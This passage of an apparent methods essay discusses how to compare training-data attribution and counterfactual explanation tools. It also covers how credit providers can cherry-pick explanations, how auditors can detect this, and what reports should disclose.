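$$\sum_i p_iq_i\le\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2\ \sum_i q_i^2}$$

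| Second tool's overlap with itself | Highest possible overlap between the tools | Observed overlap of 3 as a share of this |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 39% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 71% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 100% |

If the second tool is as stable as the first, the tools agree about half as much as their seed variation allows, so seed variation alone does not explain their disagreement. If runs of the second tool with different seeds share only 1.5 instances on average, seed variation limits the overlap between the tools to three, and there is no evidence that they tend to select different instances.

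This limit doesn't apply if both tools explain the same trained network while the self-overlap is measured across different networks, because sharing a network could raise the overlap between the tools above the limit. The researcher should measure the overlap between the tools on the same network and on separately trained ones.

### Testing quality separately from agreement

Agreement can't show which tool is right, so the next step is to test each tool against a reference for the question chosen at the start. Bouadi and colleagues used retraining as the reference. They removed the 5% of training instances that influence functions ranked highest, then retrained with the same number of updates. The average AUC on 22 real datasets fell by 0.013. Removing random sets of the same size lowered it by 0.002 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.004.

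When they removed 10%, the drop was larger than for random removal by 0.008 with influence functions, 0.002 with TracIn and 0.001 with TRAK, but smaller by 0.005 with the similarity tool. The random removals varied enough that the differences for TracIn and TRAK are hard to distinguish from zero. A tool can be repeatable and still be poor at finding the instances that matter. TRAK was nearly as repeatable as influence functions, with a self-correlation of 0.78 against 0.85.

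Results should then appear separately for each dataset and, where possible, each query. An average overlap of three could mean three for every query, or six for half of them and none for the rest. In the second case, the useful finding would be how the two groups of queries differ.

### Are there too many comparisons?

Comparing tools on more single instances makes the average result more precise. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues objected that this method involves too many comparisons for precise conclusions, but their objection doesn't apply when the researcher asks about the average rather than about each query.

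In their own work, they compared 164 feature rankings from their tool, eXirt, with 984 from other tools, covering 41 datasets. The results were too scattered to interpret together, so they sorted the datasets into four clusters by properties such as class balance and compared the tools within each cluster. A researcher with many queries could group them in the same way, for example by predicted class or distance from the decision boundary.

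The objection is partly right. Claims about single queries are unreliable when many queries are tested. With the top-ten lists above, two tools that picked instances at random would share at least one instance on about 96 of 1,000 queries, so a few examples of agreement don't show that two tools agree more often than chance.

The other problem is that comparisons on one model aren't independent, so Kostrzewa and Zięba treat each trained model, rather than each counterfactual, as one repetition of the experiment. Suppose a researcher trains five networks, runs 200 queries on each, and finds average overlaps of 2.4, 2.7, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.6. Treating all 1,000 results as independent, with a standard deviation of 2, gives a 95% interval of 2.9 to 3.1. Treating the five networks as the repetitions gives a wider interval, 2.4 to 3.6, which still rules out both chance and an overlap of six.

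### When the provider chooses the explanation

This procedure assumes a researcher who wants to know the answer, but a bank that has to justify a rejection may prefer some answers to others. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) use one rejected applicant from the Australian Credit dataset to illustrate the choice a bank has.

They say the example shows ten counterfactual tools giving widely varying explanations, but their table lists nine, and one of these, GeCo, found nothing. The other eight each returned a different instance. SEDC changes only the entry for a bank account, and DiCE changes only the entry for other investments. CBR makes the same change as SEDC but also shortens the applicant's time at their address, and SEDC's result shows that this second change is unnecessary. The four versions of NICE change between four and eight features,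 and WIT changes all 14, including sex.

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a bank can bring any feature into the explanation by switching tools. WIT alone is enough to do this, and with both SEDC and DiCE available, the bank can also leave any feature out. But if the bank had committed beforehand to using the explanation with the fewest changes, only the SEDC and DiCE explanations would qualify. Goethals and colleagues also warn that a provider can adjust a tool's settings, or rerun a random tool until it returns a suitable explanation.

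Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that such freedom is harmless when everyone wants the same thing, as when developers debug their own model, but dangerous when interests conflict, as when a bank expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. The provider can also influence the result by choosing the model. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression.

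Bordt and colleagues think that no explanation is uniquely correct, so an examiner can't prove that the bank chose the wrong one. They advise an examiner who can query the model to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions directly, for instance by comparing approval rates between groups. That is good advice for detecting discrimination, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to change. And once someone specifies the distance measure and which features may change, a closer valid counterfactual does prove that the bank's answer wasn't the best, although the bank usually makes those choices itself.

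### Defining and detecting cherry-picking

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* makes the accusation precise. Let $\mathcal F$ be the models a provider considered and $\mathcal A$ the tools, with each random seed counted as a separate tool. The possible explanations for a query $q$ are

$$\mathcal E(q)=\{A_f(q): f\in\mathcal F,\ A\in\mathcal A\}$$

A utility function, such as "fewer changed features is better", ranks the candidate explanations, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if it does not rank first. Taken literally, this means that if a bank openly sends an applicant its three best explanations, the second and third are cherry-picked, so the definition suits cases where the provider reports a single explanation.

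The definition refers to the utility that the provider actually adopted, but an outsider sees only the one the provider states. In one of the paper's examples, a bank rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender. Another raises it to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The first is better if the aim is to make the fewest changes. A bank that wants to hide the role of gender can return the second and then claim to prefer the smallest Euclidean distance on rescaled features, because the second has a distance of 1.025 and the first 1.044. The paper calls this kind of concealment "omittance".

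The experiments used DiCE's random search to explain a random forest trained on the Adult dataset. The simulated provider ran ten seeds per query and avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise Euclidean distance, an auditor with the code and seeds could see that some explanations weren't the closest available. When it claimed to minimise the number of changes, none of the first ten queries showed a problem, but eight of the first 100 did.

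A larger audit is less likely to miss every query that reveals the provider. If eight queries in 100 reveal it, a random sample of ten misses all eight about 42% of the time, while a sample of 50 misses all eight about 0.3% of the time.

Without the seeds, detection is much harder. The paper compared runs that could change any feature with runs that couldn't change the sensitive ones, using 50 seeds for the model and 50 for DiCE. In 25 of 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better. The figure would be around 50 if the restriction had no effect, so the full set of pairs does reveal a difference. But an auditor normally has only one set of explanations from the provider, which could easily have come from an unrestricted run with another seed.

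These tests relied on quality scores. An auditor who can rerun the tool could also count how often each feature changes. If the sex feature changes in a fair number of unrestricted runs but never in the provider's explanations, that is suspicious regardless of the scores, unless the provider has disclosed a rule against changing that feature.

What an auditor can establish depends on access:

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains hidden |
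|---|---|---|
| Code, model, seeds and stated utility | Rerun the procedure and check that each explanation ranks first | Other tools, seeds or utilities that the provider tried and left out |
| Some of these | Estimate the range of likely results | Whether an odd result comes from selection or chance |
| Explanations only | Almost nothing, unless the provider claims to use a very simple model | Nearly everything |

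The last row has an exception because a simple model can't produce every pattern. If the explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men, they can't all come from a linear model with only income and gender as inputs. Apart from such cases, any explanation could have come from some combination of model and tool. Finding one better counterfactual proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out requires checking every possible counterfactual.

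### What a report should disclose

Since detection afterwards is so limited, the cherry-picking paper recommends reducing the provider's choices in advance, through seeds fixed by policy and common standards for industries such as banking. Researchers who compare tools can also pick a flattering measure or dataset after seeing the results, so they should publish:

- the exact question, distance and permitted changes, with the date on which they fixed them
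- every tool, version and dataset they tried, including those they dropped
- the trained models, data splits, preprocessing and queries, and the rule for choosing the queries
- the settings they tried for each tool, the limit on evaluations or iterations, and the running time and hardware
- the number of failures for each tool, by type
- all seeds, each tool's agreement with itself, and the agreement expected by chance
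- the reference for quality, and the instances each tool returned for every query

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* recommends that papers introducing a new attribution tool also measure how closely it agrees with existing ones. A provider explaining a decision to an applicant should state how it ranks possible explanations, how it breaks ties, and which features it never allows to change.
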